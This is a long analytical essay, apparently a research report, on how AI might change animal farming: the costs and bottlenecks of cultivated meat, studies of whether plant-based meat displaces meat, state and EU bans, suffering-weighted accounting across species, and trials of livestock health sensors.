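*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) found that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, testing becomes the bottleneck. Testing is slow when it means growing cells. *Decoding cultured meat manufacturing* (Brenner, Lindermann and colleagues, 2026) simulated a plant that grows cells in six steps, from a small flask to a 20,000-litre tank. The number of cells has to double about 26 times, which would take three weeks even if they doubled every 20 hours without a pause. With five days for each step, plus preparation and cleaning, a batch takes 30.7 days and makes about 2,000 kg.

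The delay matters more for research than for output, because a working plant can start a new batch before the last one finishes. An engineer who changes the cells in the first flask waits a month to see what happens in the largest tank, or about 26 days if the trial stops at 2,000 litres. AI can choose better trials, run many at once and simulate some of them, but a full trial would still take almost as long.

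Each batch also uses about 59 tonnes of water, mostly for cleaning. The simulation is more reliable for time and cleaning than for feed. The simulated medium contains about 85 kg of amino acids and protein, but 2,000 kg of cells would contain about 420 kg of protein, so a real batch would need a much richer medium.

Regulatory approval adds to the delay. When a panel of company leaders at a 2026 conference had to choose between fast approval, a 100,000-litre tank and a huge drop in the price of media, most chose fast approval. Moulange and McAuliffe guess that AI might cut 6 to 12 months from a process that takes about two and a half years. In the EU, an approval covers a product made in a particular way, so a company that uses AI to improve its cells or medium may have to apply again.

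Supplying 1% of the world's meat would also require building about 530 plants like Humbird's, at a total cost of about $170 billion. Moulange and McAuliffe cite an estimate that supplying even 0.3% would take 11 to 44 times the tank capacity of today's pharmaceutical industry.

Transformative AI could make these plants much cheaper to build, because most of the money pays for work. In Humbird's figures, a 20,000-litre tank costs $1.5 million installed, of which the vessel and its stirrer account for $330,000. Nearly half of the plant's $328 million budget goes on engineering, construction, fees and a reserve for unexpected expenses. Robots that could weld, lay pipes and build other robots would reduce all these costs, although existing factories would have to make the first robots.

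### How cheap could cells get?

Some people expect cultivated meat to eventually become cheaper than any animal product, because an animal uses most of its feed to stay alive, move around and grow parts that nobody eats, such as feathers. They argue that if AI solved the engineering problems, companies could grow meat from cells using far fewer crops than a farm needs to raise animals.

But cells also burn part of their food to stay alive, and companies would make that food from crops. By a rough calculation from Humbird's figures, growing a kilogram of the more efficient cells takes about 0.85 kg of soybean meal and the sugar from about half a kilogram of maize. This is how that compares with other foods:

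| Food | Crops or feed per kg eaten |
|---|---|
| Soybean meal with as much protein as chicken | 0.4 kg |
| Cultivated chicken cells | 1.4 kg |
| Chicken | 2.4–2.8 kg |
| Shrimp | about 3 kg |

The chicken figure assumes that chickens eat 1.6 to 1.9 kg of feed per kilogram of live weight, and that 67.5% of the live weight is edible. So cells would need about half as many crops as chicken. The saving would be several times larger for grain-fed beef, which takes much more feed.

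Making protein in a tank could avoid about as much feed waste with shrimp as with chicken, although the product would have to taste like shrimp. Sceptics of the cost argument often cite shrimp as an animal that wastes little feed, because shrimp gain a kilogram of weight on less than 2 kg of feed. But that figure includes the head and shell. If a farm uses 1.5 kg of feed per kilogram of live shrimp and half of each shrimp is edible, a kilogram of peeled shrimp takes 3 kg of feed, slightly more than chicken.

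The stronger objection is that halving the crops saves very little money. The Dutch farmers' feed cost about 84 cents per kilogram of edible chicken. At the same price per kilogram of crops, the cells' food would cost about 49 cents. Humbird estimates that the enzymes for breaking down the soybean meal would use up most of the 35 cents saved. The farm's total cost was about €1.37 per kilogram of edible meat. To match that, a cultivated meat company would have to spend less than 90 cents a kilogram on everything except crops, whereas Humbird's plant, energy, labour and consumables come to about $15. The company could spend somewhat more than 90 cents and still compete, because it avoids the cost of slaughter and deboning.

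AI would lower the cost of both alternative proteins and conventional meat. Robots could build barns as well as the tanks used to grow cultivated meat, and advances in biology could improve chickens as well as cultivated cells. Cargill, one of the largest meat companies, already uses cameras to spot meat left on the bone. Moulange and McAuliffe suspect that AI will help cultivated meat more, because it has more unsolved problems and a chicken's body limits further gains. That is plausible, but at $22 a kilogram, cultivated meat would have to become about 94% cheaper to match Dutch chicken at the farm, even if chicken got no cheaper.

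If robots made nearly everything except land very cheap, including tanks, barns and enzymes, the price of each food would depend more on the amount of crops needed to make it. The relative price of cells and chicken would move towards the ratio in the table, with cells costing perhaps half as much. Breeders could narrow that gap by producing birds that need less feed, but they couldn't close it. Even the theoretical minimum for a chicken is about 1.1 kg of feed per edible kilogram, and no real bird could come close to that. Food made directly from soybeans would remain cheaper than both cells and chicken.

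By then, though, chicken might cost well under a euro a kilogram to raise. People several times richer than they are today would hardly notice a saving of 20 or 30 cents, and would probably choose by taste, habit or conscience if both products were legal.

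## Whether cheaper alternatives would displace animal products

Cheap plant-based or cultivated meat reduces the number of farmed animals only if people eat it in place of animal products. Some of it may replace beans or pasta, or add to what people eat. Displacement is the amount by which each extra kilogram of an alternative sold reduces consumption of animal products. If people buy 100 kg more plant-based chicken and therefore buy 30 kg less chicken, displacement is 30%.

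Economists have reached contradictory results on whether cheaper plant-based meat displaces animal products. Few people have been able to buy cultivated meat, so the evidence on it comes mostly from surveys and tastings.

### From a price cut to animals spared

*Assessing Cross-Price Effects of Meat Alternatives on Beef, Pork, and Chicken* (Tonsor and Bina, 2023) uses weekly sales from American shops in 2022. The average person bought 20.1 pounds of chicken, 15.3 pounds of beef and 7.6 pounds of pork there that year, but only 0.62 pounds of meat alternatives. The own-price elasticity of the alternatives was −1.22, meaning that a 1% price cut would raise the quantity sold by about 1.2%.

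Suppose the alternatives get 10% cheaper, and half of the extra sales replace chicken:

- Sales of alternatives rise by 12%, or about 11,500 tonnes across the country.
- People buy 5,750 tonnes less chicken.
- At 490 chickens per tonne, that spares 2.8 million birds a year.

This is 0.03% of the chickens that American farmers raise. If the price of chicken fell by 0.04%, people would buy enough extra chicken to cancel the effect, assuming a price elasticity of demand of 0.7.

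The assumption that half of the extra sales replace chicken is only for illustration. The actual share depends on the elasticities and on the size of each market:

displacement = (b × M) / (a × A)

Here b is the cross-price elasticity of the meat with respect to the alternative's price, M is the amount of meat people buy, a is the size of the alternative's own-price elasticity, and A is the amount of the alternative they buy. Tonsor and Bina estimate b at 0.025 for beef, 0.128 for pork and −0.031 for chicken. The negative figure means that people bought slightly more chicken when alternatives got cheaper. With these estimates, a 10% price cut has the following effects:

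| Meat | Change per extra kg of alternatives | Change in animals killed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | −0.5 kg | −25,000 |
| Pork | −1.3 kg | −220,000 |
| Chicken | +0.8 kg | +4.6 million |

The alternatives displace almost their own weight in meat, but farmers kill over 4 million more animals. This result is fragile, because Tonsor and Bina's main figures are compensated elasticities, which leave out the effect of the money shoppers save. Their ordinary elasticities lower total displacement from 96% to 19% and imply about 6 million more chickens. It's also hard to explain why a cheaper veggie burger would lead people to eat nearly its weight in extra chicken.

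### Substitute or complement?

Another study of American shop sales, *Meet the meatless* (2023) by Zhao and colleagues, found the reverse, that plant-based meat was a complement to beef and pork but a substitute for chicken, turkey and fish. If that is right, cheaper alternatives would reduce the number of farmed chickens and slightly increase the number of cattle and pigs.

*Price elasticities of meat, fish and plant-based meat substitutes* (Liu and Ansink, 2024) studied sales at 884 supermarkets in the Netherlands, where plant-based products have a larger share of the market. It describes the substitutes as complements of beef, poultry and fish, because sales of substitutes fell when those foods got more expensive. But the number of animals depends on how meat sales change when substitutes get cheaper, and none of the paper's estimates of that effect is statistically significant.

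In *Demand for Plant-Based Meat Alternatives and the Role of Habit Formation*, Neuhofer, Lusk and Ortez (2025) tracked the purchases of 7,975 American households for two years. The odds that a basket contained ground beef were 16% higher when it also contained plant-based meat. In *Disaggregated Substitution Patterns Between Plant-Based and Animal Meats*, Nouve, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divided the purchases of 136,553 households into 26 categories and found that some plant-based products were substitutes for their animal counterparts while others were complements.

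*Plant-Based versus Conventional Meat in Food Away From Home Settings* (Caputo, Lusk and Blaustein-Rejto, 2025) reports a choice experiment on meals away from home in which people could choose several foods at once. The paper combines the results with a model of livestock supply and concludes that cheaper plant-based meat is unlikely to change livestock or poultry production much.

| Study | Data | Method | Relationship of plant-based meat to animal meat |
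|---|---|---|---|
| *Meet the meatless* | US shop sales, 2017–2020 | Demand model | Complement of beef and pork, substitute for chicken |
| Tonsor and Bina | US shop sales, 2022 | Demand model | Weak substitute for beef and pork, weak complement of chicken |
| Tonsor and Bina | US survey, early 2023 | Hypothetical purchases at random prices | No significant effect on beef, pork or chicken |
| Liu and Ansink | Dutch shop sales, 2015–2018 | Demand model using prices in nearby shops | No significant effect of its price on meat sales |
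| Neuhofer and colleagues | US households, 2018–2020 | Model of what people buy together | Complement of ground beef, chicken and turkey |
| Caputo and colleagues | Choices of food away from home | Choice experiment allowing several items | Mixed |
| Nouve and colleagues | US households, 2019–2021 | Demand model | Substitute for beef patties, complement of bacon |

People can buy two foods together even if one displaces some of the other. A family with one vegetarian may buy beef and plant-based burgers on the same trip, but would buy more beef if the plant-based ones didn't exist. Neuhofer and colleagues also found that by week 50, a household that had bought plant-based meat once had 21% higher odds of buying it again and 7% lower odds of buying ground beef. Plant-based meat may have gradually displaced beef, or the households that tried it may already have been giving up beef.

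An earlier before-and-after comparison by Neuhofer and Lusk, which Tonsor and Bina cite, found that households did not eat less ground meat after first buying an alternative. But many of those households bought the alternative only once or twice, so their meat purchases over a year would not visibly change even if each of those purchases fully replaced meat.

A 2022 study by Lusk and colleagues, described by Neuhofer and colleagues, gives one of the more favourable estimates. It found that a 10% cut in the price of plant-based meat would increase the quantity of plant-based meat by 23% and reduce the number of American cattle slaughtered by 0.15%. This reduction is still small, at about 45,000 cattle a year.

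### Why the answer for chicken is so uncertain

Americans buy about 32 times as much chicken as meat alternatives in shops, so even if every extra kilogram of alternatives replaced a kilogram of chicken, chicken sales would hardly change. With Tonsor and Bina's figures, the cross-price elasticity would be zero if alternatives displaced no chicken and only 0.04 if they displaced it kilogram for kilogram. A study would have to measure the elasticity to within about 0.01 to be useful, but the standard error of Liu and Ansink's estimate for poultry is 0.09. The range between these two cases is wider in the Netherlands, where alternatives have about 4% of the market, but the estimate is still too imprecise to show how much poultry they displace.

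Prices also change for reasons that bias the models' estimates. Liu and Ansink found that when plant-based products got 1% more expensive, people bought 1.5% more of them. They think this happened because companies kept introducing better and more expensive products, which shoppers wanted. Treating all these products as one good can confuse the effect of higher quality with the effect of a higher price. The random-price experiment by Bray and colleagues suggests that promotions can bias the estimates too. Nobody has run a similar experiment in shops to see whether cheap plant-based meat reduces purchases of chicken.

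Most choice experiments avoid these problems by setting prices themselves. But they usually let people pick only one product, which makes every product a substitute by design. Anyone who picks the plant-based burger has to give up the beef one.

Uncertainty about chicken matters more than uncertainty about beef, because a tonne of chicken takes over a hundred times as many animals. But companies have mostly concentrated on beef. *What Explains the Recent Slowing Growth of the Plant-Based Meat Alternatives Market?* (Sun, Caputo and Taylor, 2025) found that, of the baskets containing plant-based beef or chicken, 77% contained only plant-based beef, 18% contained only plant-based chicken, and the rest contained both.

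### At the same price, or a lower one

Displacement may be small only because the alternatives are expensive. Plant-based meat cost $6.55 a pound in Neuhofer and colleagues' data, compared with $3.84 for ground beef. Lusk describes an experiment that offered people a beef burger and a Beyond Meat burger at the same price. About a quarter chose the Beyond burger, far more than its share of actual sales.

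But people's choices in surveys can differ greatly from what they buy. Moulange and McAuliffe cite a study in which 59% of the meals people chose hypothetically were meat-free, compared with 36% of actual sales. And some plant-based products already cost about as much as meat but haven't replaced it. Sun and colleagues put plant-based nuggets at $5.56 to $7.08 a pound and prepared chicken at $5.86 to $6.68. Only 7.3% of American households bought any plant-based meat in 2022. Among frequent shoppers who had bought plant-based chicken, 45% bought it on fewer than a fifth of their trips.

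Rethink Priorities argues in a paper that plant-based meat would not currently replace meat even if it were equally good on price, taste and convenience. Defenders of the plant-based meat industry mostly reply with a weaker claim, that matching meat on price and taste would raise sales a lot and that the products will stay niche otherwise. Both claims could be true, since sales could grow tenfold without replacing most meat.

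Prices below parity should help more. In the experiment in *Substitution patterns and price response for plant-based meat alternatives*, cutting the price of the plant-based burger led noticeably more people to choose it, while changing the price of the meat burger had little effect. If the elasticity of −1.22 held at every price, a 90% cut would multiply sales by about 17, to roughly 10 pounds per person a year. Even if each of those pounds replaced a pound of meat, they would replace only about a quarter of the beef, pork and chicken in Tonsor and Bina's data.

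That calculation isn't a forecast, because it relies on elasticities for current products and the small group of people who buy them. If shoppers couldn't tell a plant-based chicken breast from a real one, it would compete like another brand of chicken, and a small price difference could shift a large share of sales. AI that improved taste might therefore increase displacement far more than AI that only cut costs.

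### Would people eat cultivated meat?

Cultivated meat might appeal to people who dislike plant-based products, but the surveys that Moulange and McAuliffe review give only modest support for this. In one survey, about 9% of people would not eat plant-based meat but would buy cultivated meat, and another 9% might. Otherwise, mostly the same people were interested in both.

Americans who were unlikely to try cultivated meat gave various reasons:

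| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Prefer conventional meat | 37% |
| Don't think it is natural | 36% |
| Want to help farmers | 26% |
| Expect to dislike the taste or texture | 25% |

AI could improve the taste and texture of alternatives, but it can't easily change people's loyalty to farmers. Only 27% of American adults said they were very or somewhat familiar with cultivated meat, even after hearing a description of it. Many opinions about it may therefore not be firm.

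Tastings are more encouraging. In one experiment, researchers served people two ordinary burgers and told them one was cultivated, and they ranked that one higher for taste. The pieces of the supposedly cultivated burger were smaller, which might have made it seem more special. In Singapore, 100 people who had bought cultivated chicken rated their willingness to eat it again at 4.41 out of 5. But they had signed up in advance to buy it, and nobody measured whether they then ate less ordinary chicken.

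### When both foods are nearly free

Many people hope that alternatives will displace meat once they are cheaper. The main objection is that transformative AI could make both so cheap that price would no longer affect which one people choose.

Suppose chicken costs €3 a kilogram and an equally nutritious alternative costs €2. A shopper who would pay 50 cents extra for real chicken buys the alternative, because chicken costs €1 more. Now suppose AI cuts both prices by 90%. Chicken costs 30 cents and the alternative 20 cents, so the shopper buys chicken, even though the alternative is still a third cheaper. The choice depends on the difference in money, which shrinks as both prices fall. People will also get richer and probably pay more for what they like. If most people have even a slight preference for food they think of as natural, most of them will choose meat.

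This seems right about price, but it applies to conscience as well as taste. Someone who would pay 50 cents a kilogram to avoid meat from a factory farm buys ordinary meat when the alternative costs €1 more, but switches if that premium falls to 10 cents. So nearly free food would let people act on whatever preferences they have, much as they do in an experiment with equal prices. If a quarter of people, the same share as in the burger experiment, chose alternatives for all their meat, demand for meat would fall by a quarter. But at a price elasticity of 0.7, a 34% fall in the price of meat would cancel that drop.

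The argument is weakest for grain-fed beef, which would stay relatively expensive because of the land it needs, so buyers would more easily notice the saving from an alternative. For chicken, the outcome depends mainly on how preferences change, and alternatives could still displace it in three plausible ways.

**Better products.** AI might help design alternatives that improve on chicken instead of imitating it exactly, such as food that tastes better than any animal product or never carries salmonella. Friedrich describes a dinner in March 2025 at which more than 60 people from Washington politics ate cultivated meatballs and salmon. A Republican member of Congress who had tried the salmon earlier that day said, "My taste buds are dancing!" Tastings like this show that people can enjoy a product, but they don't show that people will prefer it for everyday meals. Farmers could also use AI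 to breed tastier chickens, though they can't change a living bird as freely as a food company can change a recipe.

**Companies that choose for shoppers.** Food companies choose the egg in a cake or the whey in a protein bar. A company that buys 10,000 tonnes of an ingredient saves €1 million if it pays ten cents less per kilogram. Companies also want a steady supply, and a protein made by microbes can't catch bird flu, which pushed up egg prices in 2025. Neuhofer and colleagues suggest that meat companies could mix plant protein into ground meat, and note that Tyson and Smithfield have already taken an interest in plant-based products. If plant protein replaced 30% of the chicken in nuggets, people who ate as many nuggets as before would eat 30% less chicken in them. This seems the most promising of the three for eggs, milk protein and processed chicken, but it would do little to replace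 whole chicken breasts. AI could also weaken the case for switching by making disease rarer on farms.

**Moral change.** People may come to see raising animals for food as wrong, especially once they can give it up without losing anything. *Heterogeneous Trends of Animal Product Consumption in the US* (Meyer, Freitas-Groff and Woolley, 2025) found that more Americans were avoiding meat, and that this began before modern plant-based products appeared. The growth came mostly from population turnover, and few existing shoppers changed their behaviour. Turnover takes decades, so AI could change farming much faster than turnover changes diets. Good alternatives might speed up the shift, because people find it easier to condemn something they no longer enjoy, but nobody has shown this for meat.

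### Where cultivated meat is illegal

A cheaper alternative can't displace animal products where people aren't allowed to buy it. Stone, Christopherson and Whitest's *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation* lists eight American states with bans in force or passed. Moulange and McAuliffe estimate that these states have about 21.5% of the US population. Italy and Hungary, which have about 15% of the EU's population, also have bans.

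| Place | Banned | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska | Production and sale | No end date |
| South Dakota | Production and sale | June 30, 2031 |
| Indiana | Production and sale | June 30, 2027 |
| Texas | Sale | September 1, 2027 |
| Italy, Hungary | Production and sale | No end date |

Mississippi has also become the first state to ban cultivated dairy, according to RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States*. Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* reports that making or selling cultivated meat there carries up to three months in jail. Louisiana has passed restrictions that take effect only if the Supreme Court rules that such bans are constitutional.

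The industry has challenged the bans in court, so far without much success. A federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban, ruling that federal inspection law doesn't override it. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicts that the decision will encourage other states. The Institute for Justice, a law firm, is helping the companies Wildtype and UPSIDE Foods sue Texas.

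Italy's ban on cultivated meat may not be enforceable, because the government failed to notify the EU properly. That makes little difference yet, since the EU hasn't approved any cultivated meat for sale. Approval could be hard to get, because four or more countries with over 35% of the EU's population can block it. In January 2024 Italy, France and Austria, which together have about 30%, wrote a note raising concerns about cultivated meat, and eleven other countries joined them. Moulange and McAuliffe's experts see a real risk of an EU-wide ban.

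These laws don't stop people from buying plant-based meat, although the EU decided in 2026 that companies can't call it "chicken" or "beef". A state ban also can't protect farmers' sales elsewhere. Alabama can keep cultivated chicken out of its own shops, but it can't stop Californian restaurants from buying it instead of Alabama's chickens.

### AI and the farm lobby

Ranchers have been among the main supporters of bans on lab-grown meat. The Texas beef industry backed that state's law, according to News From The States, and Plant Based News reports that the Texas and Southwestern Cattle Raisers Association, which represents 28,000 beef producers, welcomed it. Other ranchers oppose the bans, as Scott-Reid (2025) describes in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading, but Some Ranchers Are Speaking Out*.

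Advanced AI could weaken the lobby by automating barns and slaughterhouses, which would leave politicians with fewer jobs to protect. Large meat companies might also make the alternatives themselves, which would set them against ranchers who can't easily switch. And AI can help small advocacy groups with work they now can't afford, such as tracking bills in every state and finding legislators they might persuade.

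Meat companies can use the same tools, however, and they have more money and data. Several states banned cultivated meat when almost nobody could buy it, and meat companies would have a stronger reason to lobby if alternatives became a serious threat. Rich countries have kept paying farm subsidies even as the number of farmers has fallen, so the farm lobby may not lose much influence if robots replace farm workers. If other work disappears as well, voters may become more protective of the farms that remain.

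Nearly free food would also make bans on cultivated meat easier to defend, because a ban that adds only a few cents to the price of a meal might attract little opposition. On balance, AI seems more likely to strengthen the meat lobby than to weaken it, at least until meat companies earn more from alternatives than from animals. A few restaurants now sell cultivated meat, and legislators in Indiana and Texas will have to decide whether to renew their bans on it when the bans expire in 2027.

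## From the number of animals to the amount of suffering

If people keep eating animals, the amount of suffering depends on how each animal lives as well as on how many there are. For each species, multiply the two, then add up the results:

total suffering = sum of (animal-years × average suffering per animal-year)

If AI multiplies the number of animal-years by g, average suffering has to fall by 1 − 1/g for the total to stay level. With 30% more animals, that is 1 − 1/1.3, or about 23%. Here is the same calculation for some of the earlier examples:

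| Example | Change in animals | Fall in average suffering needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's broiler technology, under generous assumptions | +4% | 4% |
| Chicken 20% cheaper because of saved labour | +17% | 15% |
| Price of meat halves | +62% | 38% |
| Price of meat halves and incomes double | × 2.3 | 56% |

Total suffering can also rise while the number of animals falls. In the example of the 42-day chicken, faster growth left 17.5% fewer birds alive at any one time. If each bird suffered over 21% more per day, because of lame legs or a strained heart, total suffering would still increase.

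Counting animal-years can hide the suffering around slaughter. Broilers are caught, transported and slaughtered after 47 days of life, and dairy cows after about five years. Per animal-year, broilers therefore go through this nearly 40 times as often as dairy cows.

### Are the lives worth living?

The formula counts only suffering. Some people also count pleasure, in which case more animals can raise or lower total welfare, depending on whether the average life is better or worse than not existing. If it is better, the break-even is how far average welfare could fall before the total fell, which is 23% with 30% more animals.

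Bailey Norwood, one of the economists behind the earlier estimates of lost demand, scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. Knutsson (2013) published the scores along with an exchange of emails about them. These are for conventional farms, except for the cage-free hen:

| Animal | Score |
|---|---|
| Beef cattle | 6 |
| Dairy cow | 4 |
| Broiler | 3 |
| Cage-free hen | 2 |
| Pig raised for meat | −2 |
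| Parent of broilers | −4 |
| Sow | −7 |
| Caged hen | −8 |

Sara Shields, an animal welfare scientist at the Humane Society, gave dairy cattle 0 on the same scale, meaning their good and bad feelings cancel out. The US has about 12 million fewer dairy cows than in 1950. This decline lowers total welfare by 48 million points a year under Norwood's score of 4, leaves it unchanged under Shields's score, and raises it under any negative score.

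Norwood told Knutsson that the scores are "little more than judgment calls". Norwood's book gives the parents of broilers −7 in the text and −4 in the table, and he said −4 was correct. He also said that slaughter probably hardly affected the scores, because it is quick compared with the rest of an animal's life. Critics think the scores are far too optimistic. The score for broilers matters most. Changing it from 3 to −3 turns the chicken boom from a large gain for animals into an equally large loss.

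Ranking farms seems easier than finding the zero point. In a comparison of 74 pig farming systems in the UK, different ways of weighting the aspects of welfare gave broadly the same ranking. But we can't tell from a ranking whether closing the worst farm and opening another average one would be good.

Treating zero as the line between good and bad also implies that adding lives barely worth living keeps raising total welfare. *New article on the repugnant conclusion of effective animal altruism* adapts this puzzle, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, to argue that anyone who wants to maximise total animal welfare ought to build more confined feeding operations. People who reject that conclusion can give more weight to suffering than to pleasure, or deny that creating a happy animal is a benefit.

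Others count death itself as a harm. Sam Tucker-Davis, founder of Open Paws, a nonprofit that builds AI for animal advocates, compares farming with an imaginary industry that gives human infants happy lives and then kills them. Nobody would excuse that industry by pointing to how happy the infants had been. On this view, the number of animals slaughtered matters even if they live well.

### Comparing species

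Adding up suffering across species also requires weighting each species, since a shrimp may feel less than a chicken. Nobody knows the right weights, but shrimp are so numerous that even a small weight matters. Farms hold about 230 billion shrimp and, by a dated estimate, 19 billion chickens. If shrimp and chickens had equally bad lives relative to their capacity to suffer, shrimp as a group would suffer as much as chickens at a weight of about 8%. Producing a tonne of shrimp also takes far more animal-years than producing a tonne of chicken, so on the same assumption it would involve nearly as much suffering at a weight of only 0.1%.

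### How AI could change each life

The philosopher Bernard Rollin argued that animals on traditional farms had to be fairly healthy to be productive, and that antibiotics and ventilation weakened this link by keeping animals alive in conditions that would once have killed them. AI could weaken it further. If cameras detect disease early, a farmer can crowd more animals into a barn before losses rise. If software identifies the best time to inseminate a sow, she may have more pregnancies. AI could also help breeders push animals' bodies closer to collapse.

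Automation can also leave fewer people in the barn to notice problems the sensors miss, and a fault in the ventilation or feeding system could harm thousands of animals at once. Since large farms gain most from the technology, they may take business from smaller ones, including some where animals live better. Animals' lives would then be worse on average, even if no farm changed how it treats them.

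The same tool can often help or harm animals. A farmer might use software that predicts heat stress to cool the barn sooner, or to work out how much cooling they can skip without losing money.

Earlier treatment shortens illness, and catching an outbreak early could spare nearby flocks. Li describes American farms killing flocks infected with bird flu by shutting off the ventilation, a method that can take two to three hours.

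AI could also make it practical to judge farms by how their animals fare. Li points out that most welfare labels specify what a farm provides, such as access to the outdoors, because checking whether birds go outside takes too much labour. Cameras could check this all day. The European Commission has proposed indicators that include deaths, lameness, injuries and antibiotic use, and *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare* matches 100 studies of farm sensors to these indicators. Vion, a Dutch pork company, already gives slaughterhouse video to the AI4Animals project. The project's software saves clips of pigs that lag behind, possibly because they are injured, and of pigs that show signs of consciousness after stunning.

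Measuring animal welfare helps most when someone has to pay for poor results. According to *The Effect of Economics on the Welfare of Cattle*, bruising in slaughter cattle fell greatly once producers or transporters had to pay for it. *The Importance of Measurement to Improve the Welfare of Livestock* reports that farmers routinely track weight gain and deaths but may not track lameness, which grew steadily worse over many years among dairy cows housed on concrete.

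### What researchers have measured

Most of the evidence comes from dairy cows. Kleen and Guatteo (2023), in *Precision Livestock Farming*, found little scientific evidence that the technology had any effect. Several newer studies have tested it, with mixed results.

How much a sensor can help depends first on what it detects. Pfrombeck (2025) compared alerts from a sensor in the stomachs of 65 cows with the diseases that people diagnosed:

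| Condition | Cases | Cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Retained placenta | 11 | 64% |
| Low blood calcium | 31 | 61% |
| Mastitis | 70 | 43% |
| Infection of the womb | 24 | 25% |
| Lameness and other problems of movement | 42 | 5% |

Many alerts came several days before anyone saw signs of illness. But the sensor missed nearly all the lameness, one of the most serious welfare problems on dairy farms. False alarms are also common. In *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026) followed 102 mastitis alerts on nine German farms, and 40 of the cows later developed visible mastitis.

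Two trials by Julio Giordano's team at Cornell University show that the effect of health sensors depends on what they replace. In the first, described in Ag Proud's *Automated health monitoring using sensors*, the team gave about half of 1,249 cows a full examination every day from the third to the tenth day after calving. It examined the others mainly when a collar or milk meter raised an alert. The team diagnosed illness in 17% of the first group and 14% of the second, and found no significant difference in milk or culling. The sensors spared many healthy cows an examination, but about 15–20% of the cows never triggered an alert, and people had to spot the sick ones among them by eye.

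The second trial compared automated alerts with a daily walk through the pen, which is closer to what many farms do. Bovine Veterinarian's *The Cost of Missing Sick Fresh Cows* reports the results for 1,192 cows in Colorado:

| | Daily walk | Automated alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 24% | 61% |
| Diagnosed with a health disorder | 22% | 37% |
| Treated | 20% | 33% |
| Sold or dead within 100 days of calving | 17% | 12% |

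So the walk probably missed many sick cows. The trial didn't measure pain, and the extra cows the system found may have had milder illnesses. Still, even a small benefit could outweigh any growth in the herd. The system earned farmers about $11 more per cow, or roughly 0.2% of the value of a year's milk. Even if farmers passed all of that on to shoppers through lower prices, people would buy only about 0.15% more milk, assuming a price elasticity of 0.7. A fall of about 0.15% in average suffering per cow would offset the extra cows.

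Cameras may do better with lameness. FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* describes a University of Liverpool study of CattleEye, a system that scores how cows walk. Severe lameness was a quarter as common among the monitored cows, but the study covered only one large farm. *An evaluation of early intervention protocols* (Cramer, Shepley and colleagues, 2022), a small controlled trial using the same system, found a much smaller effect. It identified 132 cows whose walking was getting worse and put the odd-numbered ones on the list for hoof trimming. Over the next eight weeks, the trimmed cows scored worse than their previous worst on 11% of days, compared with 13% for the rest. Three of the five authors worked for CattleEye.

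Faster detection should help if somebody acts on it. In *The effects of early treatment for hindlimb lameness in dairy cows*, people checked cows on four farms for lameness every two weeks and treated some of them within 48 hours of finding them lame. Under the farmers' usual approach, the median wait for treatment was 65 days. The cows treated early had less severe foot lesions, and fewer of them were lame.

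Sensors that detect when a cow is about to calve also have a mixed record. *Intrapartum Risk Factors for Calf Morbidity and Mortality in Dairy Cattle*, a 2026 review, found two studies in which the sensors reduced calf deaths overall and one in which they reduced deaths only among the calves of first-time mothers.

These results may not carry over to chickens, fish or shrimp, which make up nearly all farmed animals apart from insects. A chicken farmer won't usually examine and treat one bird out of 30,000. On the other hand, one worker may look after thousands of birds, so a camera would replace very little human attention. Useful tools for shrimp would probably act on a whole pond. In *The impacts of AI on animal advocacy*, Aaron Boddy of the Shrimp Welfare Project gives the example of feeders that adjust when shrimp show signs of stress, which reduces overfeeding and keeps the water cleaner.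 He also expects AI to make shrimp farming more intensive.

### Restrict it or steer it?

Animal advocates disagree about whether to oppose precision livestock farming or try to shape it. Tucker-Davis wants to restrict it, and judges a reform by whether it makes the industry more or less profitable. Cage-free housing often raises costs, so it can both improve hens' lives and weaken the industry. Sensors may help some animals now, but because they lower costs, they could also help factory farming survive competition from alternatives for longer. Tucker-Davis therefore wants some groups to campaign for a ban on fully automated farms while others press governments for narrower rules, such as requiring a person on site. Supporters of restriction also argue that it is easier to stop a technology before farms have paid for it.

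Those who would rather steer the technology than ban it doubt that a ban could pass in a country like the US. They expect that if Europe passed one, farms elsewhere would use the sensors and export cheaper meat. They think advocates have the most influence now, while companies are still deciding what to measure. Some want laws that give independent inspectors access to farms' data, which would probably have more public support than a ban. Tucker-Davis agrees that transparency matters but expects companies to resist it unless they fear something worse.

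The dairy figures suggest that the sensors on sale today are unlikely to greatly increase the number of animals. Crowding is a more serious danger. Suppose better disease control lets a farmer put 10% more chickens in each barn. Housing is about 9% of the cost of raising a chicken, so the cost falls by less than 1%, and people buy hardly any more chicken. But each bird has 9% less space. Almost all of the harm comes from worse lives rather than from more birds, and a legal limit on crowding could prevent it without removing the cameras.

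The dispute then depends on whether governments would set such limits and enforce them. Opponents of the technology fear that inspectors would have to rely on companies to interpret their own secret software. That seems a good reason to demand open data before supporting any system, and to be especially strict with closed-loop systems, which *A Framework for Transparency in Precision Livestock Farming* describes as able to correct themselves without human guidance. It's a weaker reason to ban a collar that shows a farmer which cow is ill. The case for restriction gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, because both the savings and the growth in animal numbers would be much larger.

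### Can a rich world afford humane farming?

Farms treat animals badly largely because treating them well costs money. Some people therefore hope that AI will make humane farming affordable by making everyone much richer. If a family spent a tiny share of its income on food, it would hardly notice paying extra for healthier chickens with more space.

The cost is already small, though. By the European industry's estimate, meeting the European Chicken Commitment adds about 22%, or 60 cents, to the cost of a bird. If that held everywhere, meeting it for all 78.5 billion chickens killed each year would cost about €47 billion. That is less than €6 per person, or roughly 0.05% of average world income.

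Many shoppers could also afford the difference. If farm costs are 40% of the shop price, the commitment would raise the price of chicken by about 9%. The richest Europeans already pay a much larger premium for their meat, though much of that premium is for better cuts. To find out what welfare itself is worth to shoppers, *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025) asked them how much they would pay to raise the welfare scores of six kinds of farm animal. Such answers help to compare policies, but people often choose differently when spending their own money.

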